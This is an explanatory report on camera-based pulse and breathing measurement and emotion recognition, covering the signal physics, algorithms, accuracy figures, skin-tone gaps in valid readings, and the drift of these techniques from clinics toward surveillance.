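# Remote Physiological Sensing and Emotion Recognition: From Medical Tool to Surveillance

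## What do remote physiological sensing and emotion recognition claim to measure?

Remote physiological sensing measures pulse, breathing or other bodily signals without touching the person, usually with a camera. Its most common form, remote photoplethysmography (rPPG), recovers the pulse from small colour changes in skin on video. Emotion recognition is software whose makers say it can infer a person's feelings from the face, the voice, the body or physiological signals such as the pulse, though statutes define the term in their own ways. The two developed separately, the first among engineers and doctors who wanted to read the pulse without clips or electrodes, and the second among psychologists and computer scientists who wanted to measure feelings. Both now run on an ordinary camera, sometimes in the same product, and both have spread well beyond the clinic and the laboratory.

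### From skin colour to intention

*Towards passive heart health monitoring via smartphone camera* (Teasley and Poh, 2026) describes a Google research system in which a phone's front camera films the owner's face for eight seconds after each unlock. The system estimates only heart rate and resting heart rate. Other researchers and vendors infer much more from the same kind of clip, and each inference depends on the one before it.

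A video of a face records only colour. Each heartbeat pushes blood into the skin, and blood absorbs more light than the tissue around it, so the skin darkens and lightens slightly with the pulse. The change can be smaller than one step on a pixel's brightness scale, according to McDuff's survey of the field, *Camera Measurement of Physiological Vital Signs* (2021), so software has to average many pixels to find it.

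The averaged colour yields a wave whose main frequency is the pulse rate, which in most cases is very close to the heart rate. The result is straightforward to check because testers can compare it with a trusted reference measure, the electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin.

Heart-rate variability, the variation in time between successive heartbeats, is harder to measure than average heart rate because software must time every beat. Researchers often use it as an indirect sign of stress. Suppose a heart beats exactly every 800 milliseconds, or 75 times a minute, and the software places every other beat 40 milliseconds late. The measured intervals then alternate between 840 and 760 milliseconds. The average is still 75 beats a minute, but the software reports variability in a heart that has none. A camera running at 30 frames a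 second captures one frame every 33 milliseconds, so an error of that size is easy to make. *RGB Camera-based Physiological Sensing* (2021) reported that testing had centred on pulse and breathing rate, and that only preliminary work had tried to validate variability.

The next claim concerns arousal, which is how activated the body is, whatever the cause or feeling. The heart, sweat glands and blood vessels all respond to the autonomic nervous system, the part of the nervous system that works without conscious control, so changes in them carry some information about activation but much less about its cause. In *Affective Computing*, Rosalind Picard (2010), an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), describes a young autistic woman who wore a wristband that recorded skin conductance, a measure of sweating. Her skin conductance fell while she paced before a delayed talk,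 peaked while she gave the talk, and then stayed high as she dealt with faulty audio-visual equipment. The wristband recorded the level, but interpreting it required her account of the evening.

Stress is narrower than arousal because it is activation caused by a demand or threat. To infer stress from arousal, an analyst has to rule out other causes, such as climbing stairs, a fever or amusement. Identifying a specific emotion takes still more information, since fear, anger and delight can all raise the heart rate. Emotion researchers commonly separate arousal from valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is, and vendors usually infer valence from the face. McDuff saw little evidence that physiological signals without context carry enough information to determine an emotional state.

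Emotion also has no reference measurement comparable to the ECG for heart rate. When Picard read the psychology literature of the early 1990s, she found more than a hundred definitions of emotion and a general reliance on questionnaires that psychologists knew were unreliable. Anyone who tests emotion software therefore compares its output with a judgement, such as the person's own report, a label from someone watching the video, or the experimenter's assumption that a difficult arithmetic task made people stressed.

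Of all the claimed measurements, intentions, especially deceit, are the furthest removed from what the sensors record. Both a liar and an honest traveller about to miss a flight may be afraid, so proof that software can detect fear would not show that it can detect lying.

Medical researchers have a vocabulary for keeping such steps apart. Goldsack, Coravos and colleagues (2020), in *Verification, analytical validation, and clinical validation (V3)*, split the testing of body sensors into three stages:

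- **Verification** is a bench test of the sensor: does the camera record light correctly?
- **Analytical validation** is a test on people of the algorithm's output against a reference measure: does the computed heart rate match the ECG?
- **Clinical validation** asks whether the output identifies the condition or state that someone wants to know about, in a stated population and a stated use.

Comparing a camera's heart rate with an ECG is analytical validation. Even a close match doesn't test whether the camera can detect stress, and a good result for stress wouldn't test whether it can detect deceit. Results from one group of people may not hold for another, so an algorithm for walking speed that researchers validated in healthy adults under 65 still needs testing in patients with multiple sclerosis. The accuracy required also depends on the use. Goldsack and colleagues point out that a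 precise heart rate matters a great deal for detecting an irregular heartbeat in high-risk patients, and less for tracking the resting pulse of young athletes.

### How to read an accuracy figure

Testers evaluate a quantity such as heart rate by measuring how far off the reading is, and a label such as "stressed" by measuring how often the software assigns it to the right people.

| Measure | What it is | Illustration |
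|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | Average size of the errors, in units, ignoring direction | ECG gives 60, 80 and 100 beats per minute, camera gives 63, 76 and 105: the errors are 3, 4 and 5, so the mean is 4 |
| Mean absolute percentage error | Average size of the errors as a share of the true value | Each of those three errors is 5% of the ECG value, so the mean is 5% |
| Limits of agreement | Range that holds about 95% of the differences between system and reference | Differences that average 0 with a standard deviation of 5 beats give limits of about −10 and +10 |
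| Valid-reading rate | Share of recordings from which a system returns any reading at all | 430 readings from 1,000 videos is 43% |
| Sensitivity | Share of people with the condition whom a classifier flags | 9 flagged out of 10 stressed people is 90% |
| Specificity | Share of people without the condition whom it leaves alone | 891 left alone out of 990 unstressed people is 90% |
| Base rate | How common the condition is among the people tested | 10 stressed people in 1,000 is 1% |

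The average error of a heart rate monitor does not show how far off a single reading can be, as a test of Google's phone system illustrates. In *Passive Heart Rate Monitoring During Smartphone Use in Everyday Life*, an earlier preprint of the study, Liao, Di Achille and colleagues (2025) tested the system on 101 people who used their own phones as usual while wearing an ECG chest strap. The mean absolute error was 4.58 beats per minute and the mean absolute percentage error was 6.09%, within the 10% that the industry accepts. But the limits of agreement ran from −11.3 to 10.3 beats per minute, so a single reading of 70 is compatible with a true heart rate anywhere from about 60 to 81. That is precise enough for following an average over weeks but rather imprecise for judging one moment.

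The valid-reading rate in the preprint was 43.1%. The software gives each estimate a confidence score and discards those with low scores, so the error figures cover only the remaining videos. The system returned a reading from 58% of videos of people with the lightest skin, 45% in the middle group and 25% in the darkest, so the remaining videos were not a random sample. In the laboratory, it succeeded more often with people at rest (78.4%) than with people who had just exercised (62.1%). A low error combined with a low valid-reading rate means that the system is accurate when it returns a reading.

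For classifiers the figure that people most often leave out is the base rate. What an employer or a border guard wants to know is the chance that a flagged person really has the condition, and that depends on all three classifier measures at once:

chance that a flag is right = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

The classifier in the table has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Among 1,000 people of whom 10 are stressed, it flags 9 of the 10 and also 99 of the 990 others, so only 9 of its 108 flags, about 8%, are right. If half of the 1,000 are stressed, as in a laboratory study that gives half its participants a stressful task, it flags 450 people correctly and 50 wrongly, so 90% of its flags are right. A laboratory accuracy figure is therefore a poor guide to how often flags will be right where the condition is rare, even if the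 software's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

### Two lines of work, and the products that joined them

Photoplethysmography dates from the 1930s, and for most of its history it needed a dedicated light source, usually in a probe on the finger or ear. Around 2000, a German group led by Blazek measured blood volume in skin without contact, using a near-infrared camera. In *Remote plethysmographic imaging using ambient light*, Verkruysse, Svaasand and Nelson (2008) used consumer cameras costing under $200, set on a tripod one to two metres from volunteers, in daylight and ordinary fluorescent light. After one volunteer did 50 knee bends, the video showed the heart rate falling from about 102 to 66 beats per minute over two minutes of sitting still. Readings agreed closely with those of a commercial pressure cuff. The researchers proposed medical and athletic uses: triage, sport, and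 the study of port wine stains, a kind of birthmark that doctors treat with lasers.

From the late 1960s the psychologist Paul Ekman argued that people everywhere recognise a small set of basic facial expressions. In 1978 he and Wallace Friesen published the Facial Action Coding System, which breaks any expression down into "action units", each produced by particular facial muscles. A trained human coder can score these units from film, and software later took over the scoring.

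Picard brought computing to the subject in 1995, when she defined affective computing as "computing that relates to, arises from, and deliberately influences emotion". Few people took it seriously at first. A journal rejected her manifesto, and one reviewer thought it belonged in an in-flight magazine. By 2010 the field had its own journal, and Picard listed both MIT and Affectiva, a company that sold emotion measurement, as her affiliations.

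That same year, *Non-contact, automated cardiac pulse measurements using video imaging and blind source separation* (Poh, McDuff and Picard, 2010) brought the two lines together. It combined automatic face tracking with a basic webcam to measure the pulses of three people at once, without an operator marking out patches of skin. Poh and McDuff later worked on Google's phone system. Picard's interest in the webcam pulse always went beyond the heart. In *Improvements in Remote Cardio-Pulmonary Measurement Using a Five Band Digital Camera*, McDuff, Gontarek and Picard recorded ten people at rest and under stress, and wrote that the method had "great potential for healthcare and affective computing".

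Commercial products combined the two within three years. Microsoft unveiled the Xbox One games console in May 2013 with a new version of its Kinect sensor. Engadget's *Xbox One's Kinect discerns heartbeat and who has the controller* (2013) reported that the sensor estimated heart rate from the colour of the player's face, and Quartz's *Microsoft's new Kinect is your nurse, trainer, and shrink* (2013) reported that it also read facial expression. Microsoft's developer documentation, *Face tracking*, warned that some users look happy when they are not, and that nobody should treat the "Happy" reading as an exact translation to emotion.

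Sellers of research software made bolder claims. In 2014 Tasli, Gudi and den Uyl presented a way to add camera-based pulse measurement to a program for analysing facial expressions, and it became part of FaceReader, a product of the Dutch company Noldus. FaceReader now has one module for action units and another for heart rate, heart-rate variability and breathing rate. On the product page, Noldus invites customers to "Measure stress, excitement, or focus with just a webcam", which implies that mental states can be measured from skin colour. Noldus (2026) also acknowledges, in a question-and-answer document for users, that heart-rate errors are higher for people with darker skin.

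### When a technique changes its use

Much regulation of medical products depends on their intended purpose, which is the use the manufacturer declares. Goldsack and colleagues explain that regulators in the United States judge what a manufacturer claims for a product, not what the product can do. A manufacturer can move the same hardware and software into or out of the medical device category by rewriting the description.

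Capability transfer means using a technique for a purpose other than the one it was developed or validated for. Surveillance scholars have an older and more critical term, function creep, which the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops defines in *The concept of function creep* (2021) as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper ...". The change is imperceptible because each step looks like a small extension, and people notice only later that the system now does a different job. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, gives the example of a company that installs a system to control who enters its grounds, then uses it to track attendance. Capability transfer is a little wider than Koops's definition because it also covers cases where no existing system changes, such as when a new company builds a product on published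 methods.

Camera-based pulse measurement is easy to move into new settings because it needs no special hardware and no cooperation from the person. McDuff's survey cites reasonably precise measurements from as far as 50 metres. In 2021, McDuff also foresaw police or soldiers using it to look for people who seem "nervous", and employers using it to screen job applicants for heart conditions during interviews. Since then, remote sensing or emotion recognition, and occasionally both, have appeared in psychiatric wards, lorry cabs, offices, airports, land borders, police interview rooms and prisons.

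## How does a camera measure a heartbeat?

Software that takes a pulse from video has to find a colour change too small for a person to notice, in footage where movement and lighting cause much larger ones. Most systems first find the face, then average the colour over the skin, remove as much of the effect of movement and lighting as they can, and look for a rhythm in what remains.

### Light from the surface and light from below

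Part of the light that falls on a face bounces straight off the surface. This specular reflection, seen as the shine on a forehead, has the colour of the lamp and carries almost no information about the blood underneath. The rest enters the skin, scatters and comes back out as diffuse reflection, which has the colour of skin. Some of this light has passed through small blood vessels, and that portion dims slightly with each heartbeat. Haemoglobin, the pigment that makes blood red, absorbs green light much more strongly than red, so the pulse shows up best in the camera's green channel.

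Researchers still disagree about part of this account. *Remote Photoplethysmography Rarely Considered Factors* (2020) describes a rival explanation, in which deeper arteries squeeze the capillaries above them with each beat. It also describes a second source of signal, the very slight tilting of the head caused by the pulse in the neck arteries. The dispute matters little for measuring heart rate, since all of these effects repeat once per beat, but it matters more for measuring the exact shape or timing of the pulse wave.

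Engineers write the mixture down as a skin reflection model. For C(t), the average red, green and blue of a patch of skin at time t, the model is:

C(t) = I(t) × [L × (s₀ + s(t)) + K × d₀ + P × p(t)] + noise

I(t) is the brightness of the light. L is the colour of the lamp, which multiplies the shine. The shine has a constant part s₀ and a part s(t) that changes as the head moves. K is the colour of the skin, and d₀ is the steady amount of light the skin returns. The pulse is p(t), and P sets how strongly it affects each of the three colours. The version in *Overcoming Difficulty in Obtaining Dark-skinned Subjects for Remote-PPG by Synthetic Augmentation* (2021) allows the lamp's brightness to vary but assumes its colour stays the same. The camera records C(t), from which the software has to recover p(t).

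This is possible because P differs from L and K. *Improved motion robustness of remote-PPG by using the blood volume pulse signature* shows that blood and bloodless skin absorb colours differently enough for the pulse to vary along one direction in colour space. Engineers can calculate that direction if they know the light and the camera's colour filters.

### Averaging the skin

A face detector locates the face in each frame, and the software averages the pixels inside it. Random noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of pixels, so averaging 10,000 pixels reduces it by a factor of 100. Averaging can also detect changes smaller than one brightness level, which a single pixel can't record because it stores only whole numbers. If the true brightness of the skin drops from 100.6 to 100.2, noise makes the pixels vary, but more of them now record 100 and fewer record 101,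 so the average falls.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *PHASE-Net*, note that the forehead and cheeks carry a strong pulse signal, while facial expressions and shine overwhelm it elsewhere. The signal also depends on the angle of the skin. In the model that *CanonicalPhys* (2026) uses, the amount of pulse-carrying light is proportional to the cosine of the angle by which the skin is turned away from the camera, so skin turned 60 degrees away returns half as much as skin that faces it. Shine is also strongest at these glancing angles. The *CanonicalPhys* software therefore gives more weight to skin that faces the camera.

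### Cancelling the lamp and the shine

Averaging leaves three curves, one for each colour. The plane-orthogonal-to-skin method (POS), which Wenjin Wang, Gerard de Haan and two colleagues published in 2016, is a standard way of combining them. It divides each curve by its own average over a window of about 1.6 seconds, which turns brightness into proportional change and takes out the skin's own colour. From the normalised curves Rn, Gn and Bn it forms two mixtures:

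X = Gn − Bn

Y = Gn + Bn − 2Rn

It then adds them, in a proportion that depends on how much each one varies within the window (σ is the standard deviation):

pulse = X + (σ(X) ÷ σ(Y)) × Y

To see why this works, suppose a patch of skin has average values of 150 for red, 100 for green and 75 for blue.

| What changes | Red | Green | Blue | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lamp brightens by 5% | +5% | +5% | +5% | 0 | 0 |
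| The head tilts, adding 1.5 units of white shine to each colour | +1% | +1.5% | +2% | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| Blood drains from the skin between beats | +0.3% | +0.8% | +0.5% | +0.3 | +0.7 |

Changes in the lamp's brightness don't affect X and Y because they change all three colours in the same proportion. Geometrically, X and Y span the plane at right angles to that shared direction, hence the name. Shine lowers X and raises Y, whereas the pulse moves both the same way. When shine dominates, Y varies three times as much as X, so the formula adds a third of Y to X. The shine then cancels (−0.5 + 0.5 = 0), while the pulse remains (0.3 + 0.23 = 0.53).

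The cancellation works this well only with white light and strong shine. A lamp that changes colour or a television flickering on someone's face violates the model's assumption, and the changes in light show up in the result. Zhao and colleagues credit methods of this type with founding the field, but note that they often fail under complex movement or severe changes in lighting.

### From a wave to a number

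The output is a noisy wave. The software discards frequencies too low or too high to be a heartbeat. In *Weighted Combination and Singular Spectrum Analysis Based Remote Photoplethysmography Pulse Extraction*, Xi, Wu and colleagues (2025) keep 0.7 to 4 hertz (cycles per second), or 42 to 240 beats a minute. A Fourier transform then splits the wave into regular oscillations and gives the strength of each. Multiplying the frequency of the strongest oscillation by 60 gives the heart rate in beats a minute.

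The length of the clip limits how finely the transform can distinguish heart rates. The transform tests frequencies that complete a whole number of cycles in the clip, so in an eight-second clip they are one eighth of a hertz apart, or 7.5 beats a minute. A heart beating 72 times a minute completes 9.6 cycles in eight seconds, which falls between nine cycles (67.5 beats a minute) and ten (75). Software that picks the strongest frequency reports 75. A faster camera wouldn't help, because the clip would still last eight seconds. A one-minute clip would reduce the spacing to one beat a minute, but people rarely keep still for that long.

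Interpolating between neighboring frequencies solves most of the problem. For a clean wave at 72 beats a minute, the strengths at 67.5 and 75 are in the ratio 2 to 3, so the average weighted by strength is (2 × 67.5 + 3 × 75) ÷ 5 = 72. Noise shifts the ratio somewhat. Interpolation also can't separate rhythms closer together than about one step, which here is 7.5 beats a minute. If someone nods to music at 76 beats a minute while their heart beats at 72, the two rhythms merge into one peak.

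### Why timing each beat is harder

Heart-rate variability is calculated from the timing of each beat, which a face video captures less precisely than an ECG. *Validation of smartphone-based heart rate variability measurement against ECG* explains that the ECG is the standard instrument because it samples the signal very often and each heartbeat leaves a distinctive peak. The pulse wave in the face has a rounder peak and arrives after a delay that can vary. With 33 milliseconds between frames, software that assigns each beat to the nearest frame may place it up to 17 milliseconds early or late.

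RMSSD, a common measure of variability, is the root mean square of the differences between successive beat-to-beat intervals. If the rounding errors are independent, they alone give a perfectly regular heart an RMSSD of about 24 milliseconds. They raise a true value of 40 to about 46, and a true value of 20 to about 31. The distortion is therefore worst in people with low variability, which researchers tend to associate with stress. Software can reduce the error by fitting a smooth curve through the frames and finding the peak between them, if the wave is clean enough.

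Cameras also blur the pulse wave before any software analyzes it. *Designing Reproducible Test Environments for rPPG* (2026) describes a test by the makers of Lifelight, a pulse-reading app. They put a printed face in a closed box, lit it with LEDs that imitated a pulse, and filmed it with iPads and three models of phone. The devices weakened fast oscillations more than slow ones, partly because each frame averages the light over its exposure time. Phone makers' noise reduction can add to the effect. Heart rate can still be measured well enough because it is near the slow end of the range, but the fine shape of each beat depends on the faster oscillations.

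Some products aim for something between an average over many beats and the timing of each beat. *Facial video photoplethysmography for measuring average and quasi-instantaneous heart rate* (Pstras, Okupnik and colleagues, 2025) compared one of them with an ECG in 35 seated volunteers, averaging heart rate over 60, 10 and 4 seconds. At 72 beats per minute, four seconds contains about five beats, so even the shortest window gives only an average and can't show when each beat occurred.

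### What a neural network learns

POS relies on an engineer's assumptions about light and skin, whereas a neural network learns from examples how to combine the pixels. Google's phone system was trained on 225,773 face videos from 495 people, with heart rates from an ECG as the reference. Liao and colleagues describe how its software shifts each frame to keep the face in place, crops it, and shrinks it to 32 by 32 pixels. Then it subtracts each frame from the next.

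The subtraction removes whatever stays the same, such as skin colour and the shape of the face, and shrinks slow changes. Suppose the light drifts by 5 brightness units over eight seconds while the pulse swings by 0.8. At Google's 15 frames a second, the drift changes the brightness by 0.04 from one frame to the next, and the pulse changes it by up to 0.2. The subtraction therefore reduces the drift from about six times the size of the pulse to about a fifth. The rhythm survives because the frame-to-frame differences of a regular wave repeat at the same rate as the wave. When the team left this step out, the error on its tuning videos rose from 10.4 to 12.1 beats a minute.

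An ordinary image network processes one frame at a time, and a single frame contains no pulse. Google's temporal-shift network has five blocks of layers, and each block shifts some of the values computed for one frame into neighbouring frames. The calculation for each frame then includes some information from earlier or later frames, with almost no extra computation, which matters on a phone. The network outputs one value per frame, and these values form an artificial pulse wave.

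A Fourier transform inside the network turns that wave into a probability for each heart rate between 40 and 180 beats a minute, and the system reports the probability-weighted average. If the probabilities are 25% for 71, 50% for 72 and 25% for 73, it reports 72. This resembles the interpolation above, except that the weights depend on training. (The preprint gives the frequency bins as 1 hertz wide, presumably a mistake for one beat a minute, since 1 hertz is 60 beats a minute.) The designers also played training videos at 0.8 to 1.2 times their normal speed, so that a recording of a heart beating at 72 could provide examples of rates from about 58 to 86.

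One weakness of neural networks is that they can learn the quirks of the footage they trained on. In *Memory-efficient Low-latency Remote Photoplethysmography through Temporal-Spatial State Space Duality*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested one trained network on several video collections. Its error was about twenty times larger on a collection with varied lighting and activity than on a small controlled one.

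A network of this type also produces a heart rate for any clip, including one with no face in it. Google's confidence gate discards clips with low scores. It bases the score on entropy, which measures how spread out the network's probabilities are, and a wider spread gives a lower score. The entropy is zero when the network puts all the probability on one heart rate. The gate's cutoff is an entropy of 3.17. With natural logarithms and bins of one beat per minute, that is roughly the entropy of an even spread over 24 neighbouring rates, so the gate is fairly lenient.

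Liao and colleagues chose that cutoff so that the average error stayed under 8% in each skin-tone group and differed by less than three percentage points between groups. As a result, some groups get fewer readings than others. The gate measures the network's confidence, which usually but not always matches its accuracy. Steady chewing or rocking, for example, could produce a sharp peak at the wrong rate.

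### What weakens the signal

Melanin, the pigment that darkens skin, lies mostly above the blood vessels, so light must cross it on the way in and out. If the melanin lets through 80% of the light each way, 64% gets through both crossings, but at 50% each way, only 25% does. Melanin doesn't dim the glare from the skin's surface, so the pulse signal from darker skin is weaker relative to the same glare and sensor noise. Incandescent bulbs weaken the signal further because they give off little green light. Liao and colleagues suggest adjusting the camera's exposure and making more attempts when the signal is weak.

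In dim light, sensor noise obscures the pulse. Xi and colleagues compared footage at 11 light levels. At 100 lux, about the level of a poorly lit corridor, the pulse stands out clearly in the green channel. At around 4 lux the noise is as strong as the pulse, and at 1 lux the picture is almost black. As the light dims, the pulse fades from the red and blue channels before the green, which undermines any method that compares colours, including POS. Xi and colleagues use green alone and favour pairs of oscillations in which one is twice as fast as the other, because a real pulse wave has such an overtone.

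Movement is usually the larger problem. According to Zhao and colleagues, the disturbance from head movement, expressions and changing light is orders of magnitude larger than the pulse signal. Rhythmic movement is especially troublesome because its frequency can overlap with that of a heartbeat. A runner taking 150 steps a minute shakes the picture at 2.5 hertz, well inside the range where the software looks for a pulse. In Google's study, the people with the largest errors were often talking or moving their heads. Teasley and Poh propose using the phone's motion sensor to pick out still moments.

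A mask covers the cheeks, a hat or fringe can cover the forehead, and a beard also hides skin. Covering part of the face can also stop the software from finding the face. Google's gate is partly meant to reject such clips.

Video compression does a different type of damage. Common formats save space by storing only the changes between frames, and they drop changes too small for viewers to notice, which is a fair description of the pulse. Where the encoder copies a block of skin unchanged from the previous frame, the block's colour stays frozen while the real skin darkens, and no amount of averaging brings the change back. Researchers go to some trouble to avoid this. The Lifelight team records uncompressed video, and Google's study saved every frame as a separate high-quality image after locking the exposure, focus and colour balance. (Software can also erase the pulse from a video deliberately,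 without visibly changing the picture.)

### Surveillance footage and distance

An ordinary security camera introduces most of the problems these researchers try to prevent. It compresses video heavily, adjusts its own exposure and often films from above at an angle. At night, many models also switch to infrared, which blood absorbs much less than green light.

Distance by itself may be less of an obstacle. A high-definition camera with a 90-degree view, 10 metres from a person, covers a scene 20 metres wide with 1,920 pixels, so a face is about 14 pixels across and contains fewer than 300 pixels. If random noise shifts each pixel by 2 units, the average over the face varies by only about 0.12, while the pulse changes it by perhaps 0.8, so in theory the pulse is still detectable. A long lens would help further by filling the frame with the face, and McDuff's survey includes camera measurements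 of a pulse from 50 metres away.

The calculation leaves out compression and movement, which both affect cameras in stations and shops. The usual research videos don't fill this gap because, according to Liao and colleagues, researchers recorded the existing collections almost entirely in laboratories, many of them with digital SLR or specialist cameras. Even in Google's own laboratory test, the one participant who yielded no reading was sitting far from the camera, and the software failed to locate that person's face in 62.5% of cases. It is therefore reasonable to think that a good camera can take the pulse of a still, well-lit person across a large room, but much less safe to assume that the same can be done with stored security footage of people walking about.

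### Radar, Wi-Fi and sound

Radio and sound waves can be used to measure a heartbeat without a view of the skin because they detect movement. Each beat shifts the surface of the chest by a fraction of a millimetre, on top of the larger movement of breathing. *PrivyWave* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) explains that radar detects this movement by sending out a radio wave and comparing the echo with the original. When the chest moves by a distance x, the phase of the echo (its position within the wave's cycle) shifts by 4πx ÷ λ, where λ is the wavelength. A movement of 0.2 millimetres produces a shift of about 37 degrees for a 77-gigahertz radar, which has a wavelength of 3.9 millimetres, and about one degree for 2.4-gigahertz Wi-Fi, which has a wavelength of 12.5 centimetres.

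Gao and colleagues report that millimetre-wave radar works at up to 3 to 5 metres and through clothing. Wi-Fi signals can also pass through walls. An ordinary smartphone can detect a heartbeat at 0.5 to 1.5 metres by sending and receiving sound just above the range of most adults' hearing. None of these methods depends on skin colour or lighting, but other body movements disturb them, as they do a camera. Gao and colleagues warn that any nearby router or smart speaker could become a hidden heart monitor, but by their own description, sensing a heartbeat by Wi-Fi currently needs expensive specialist radio equipment. Covert monitoring by smartphone is a nearer prospect, though only at close range.

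## How accurate are camera readings of vital signs?

A camera can measure the heart rate of someone sitting still in good light to within one or two beats a minute. Breathing rate readings are nearly as accurate in the limited testing so far. Blood oxygen readings are largely unproven, and blood pressure readings have generally fallen short of medical standards. Accuracy drops when people move normally. Many published figures leave out people the software failed to read, so how often it gets a valid reading matters as much as the error.

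### Heart rate in everyday use

The largest test so far is Google's study of its phone system, which *Nature* published in June 2026. Teasley and Poh describe a programme with nearly 700 participants and more than 350,000 video clips. The team trained the software on clips of 365 people, filmed in a laboratory in different lighting and at different levels of activity while an ECG recorded their heartbeats. It then tested the software on another 104 people.

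The everyday test lasted eight days and involved 231 participants, who used their own phones while wearing an ECG chest strap and a Fitbit. The team's app filmed them more than 200 times a day on average. Each evening they reviewed their clips and chose whether to upload them. The final test used 101 of these people, whose videos the software had never trained on.

The team grouped people by the Monk Skin Tone scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest). The average error against the ECG was 5.04% in the light group (1 to 4), 5.12% in the medium group (5 to 7) and 7.84% in the dark group (8 to 10), and 6.09% overall. The system met both targets Google had set in advance, which were an error below 10% in every group and no group more than five percentage points worse than the others. On the same clips, none of 15 leading published methods had an error below 10% in all three groups.

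The gap was wider in the laboratory. In the preprint, Liao and colleagues report errors of 3.8%, 4.4% and 8.9% for the lightest, middle and darkest groups. The 95% confidence interval for the darkest group extended to 12.6%, above the 10% limit. That group's error was largest under incandescent bulbs.

All these errors were measured only on clips that passed the confidence gate, so a system can meet its target for every group and still fail to read some people most of the time. Suppose the software films someone 100 times. In 25 clips the pulse is clear and the error averages 5%. In the other 75, noise swamps the pulse and the error averages 25%. Without a gate, the average error is 20%. With a perfect gate, it falls to 5% and the software meets its target, but it returns no reading for 75 of the 100 clips.

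In everyday use, the preprint's valid-reading rate fell from 58% in the group with the lightest skin to 25% in the group with the darkest. This gap did not violate Google's targets, which limited only the size of the errors and the difference in error between groups, not how often people got a reading.

How much failed readings matter depends on the use. The system needs 20 valid readings to produce a daily resting heart rate, which takes about 35 unlocks if 58% of readings succeed and 80 if 25% do. Most people in the study unlocked their phones often enough even at the lower rate. The daily figure differed from the Fitbit's by 4.39 beats a minute on average, though for the group with the darkest skin it was not reliably within the target of five until the third day.

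A clinic that films each patient once would have a much bigger problem. With three tries, about 93% of the lightest-skinned group would get a reading, compared with 58% of the darkest-skinned. These estimates assume that each try succeeds or fails independently, but a dim room would probably spoil all three. Skin tone may not explain the whole gap, because Liao and colleagues could not rule out differences between the groups in phones, lighting and physical activity.

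### Heart rate in patients

Illness can change both the circulation and the rhythm of the heart, so a good result in volunteers needs repeating in patients. *Contactless Assessment of Heart Rate Using a Smartphone and Remote Photoplethysmography* (Cheung, Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on 161 patients at a Hong Kong emergency department. The team filmed them with an iPhone in 25-second videos while a research nurse measured their heart rate with a standard hospital device. Across 478 videos, the mean absolute error was 1.38 beats a minute. The limits of agreement were about −2.9 to 4.0, within the five beats either way that the team had defined as clinically acceptable. Patients also preferred the camera, rating its comfort at 98 out of 100 against 87 for the nurse's measurement.

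The patients were well enough to walk, and 96% had skin of type III or IV on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (palest) to VI (darkest). The result is good evidence for triage of walking patients in Hong Kong, but it has little bearing on people with very dark skin or those who arrive by ambulance.

*Clinical Validation of rPPG-Enabled Contactless Pulse Rate Monitoring Software* (2026) compares the software's readings with an ECG in 50 people with cardiovascular disease, also in Hong Kong. Some of the researchers work for PanopticAI, which sells the software. The patients rested for five minutes and then sat in front of an iPhone and an iPad at eye level. The mean absolute error was 1.06 beats a minute, and most errors fell between −5.4 and 5.8.

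The researchers cut each video into twelve 25-second clips, let the software discard those with a weak signal, and then removed by hand any in which the patient turned away or covered part of the face. Twelve clips from each of two cameras for 50 people would make 1,200, and the analysis used 817 clips from 47 people, or about two thirds. The researchers note that a clinic would need an automatic way to catch the clips they removed by hand.

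A camera measures pulse rate, which matches heart rate in most people but can miss some of the irregular rhythms that doctors most want to find. In one patient, the camera reading stayed at around 72 beats a minute while the ECG ranged from 72 to 100. The likely cause is extra heartbeats that push too little blood to the skin to make a pulse. The ECG records the electrical signal of such a beat, but the face barely changes colour, so a better camera would not solve the problem. A finger clip misses these beats too.

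Both Hong Kong studies had much smaller errors than the 4.58 beats a minute in Google's everyday test. Much of the difference probably comes from the Hong Kong patients holding still and being filmed for three times as long.

### Breathing rate

Software can measure breathing from chest movement, which makes the measurement less dependent on colour changes in the skin. *Clinical validation of non-contact vital signs in an emergency department setting* (Padaki, Zarzour and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of software from the American company Presage Technologies on 111 people at a Houston hospital. The subjects were hospital staff and patients' friends and relatives, and the team excluded anyone who needed immediate care. Nearly half had skin of type V or VI. They sat in a separate room facing two phones and a webcam while a monitor recorded their heartbeats and the carbon dioxide in their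 breath. Researchers then counted the heartbeats and breaths by hand.

The software returned a breathing rate in 94% of attempts and a heart rate in 83%. The root-mean-square error, an average that gives extra weight to large errors, was 1.7 breaths a minute for breathing and 1.6 beats a minute for heart rate. That is about 11% of a typical breathing rate of 16, but about 2% of a heart rate of 75. About 96% of the heart readings were within the three beats a minute that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts, and 89% of the breathing readings were within its limit of two breaths a minute.

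Nobody in the study had a heart rate above 106 or a breathing rate above 26, so the study did not test the camera at the very fast rates that signal an emergency. Control over the setting also mattered. Padaki and colleagues cite an earlier test of the same technology in a less controlled place, where the correlation with the reference was about 0.95 for heart rate but only 0.65 for breathing. A correlation of 0.65 means that the reference explains less than half of the variation in the camera's readings. That test used older software and a rougher reference (someone counting breaths by eye), so the camera may not be the only cause of the weak correlation. The funding for the Houston study came through Presage from a US Defense Department award.

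### Blood oxygen

A pulse oximeter, the clip hospitals put on a finger, estimates the share of haemoglobin carrying oxygen by comparing how strongly the pulse shows up in red light and in infrared. An ordinary camera filters out most infrared, so software has to compare red with blue or green, or use a neural network trained to find a pattern in all three colours.

*Contactless Blood Oxygen Saturation Estimation from Facial Videos Using Deep Learning* reports that one such network has an average error of 1.27 percentage points on VIPL-HR, a public video collection. That is well below the international limit of 4 for an approved oximeter, but healthy people nearly always have a saturation between about 95% and 99%. Software that answered 97% for everybody would be off by an average of 1.2 points across five people at 95, 96, 97, 98 and 99, and it would miss every patient with dangerously low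 oxygen. The makers of VIPL-HR varied lighting and head movement, not oxygen levels, so a low average error there is weak evidence that a camera can recognise a dangerous reading.

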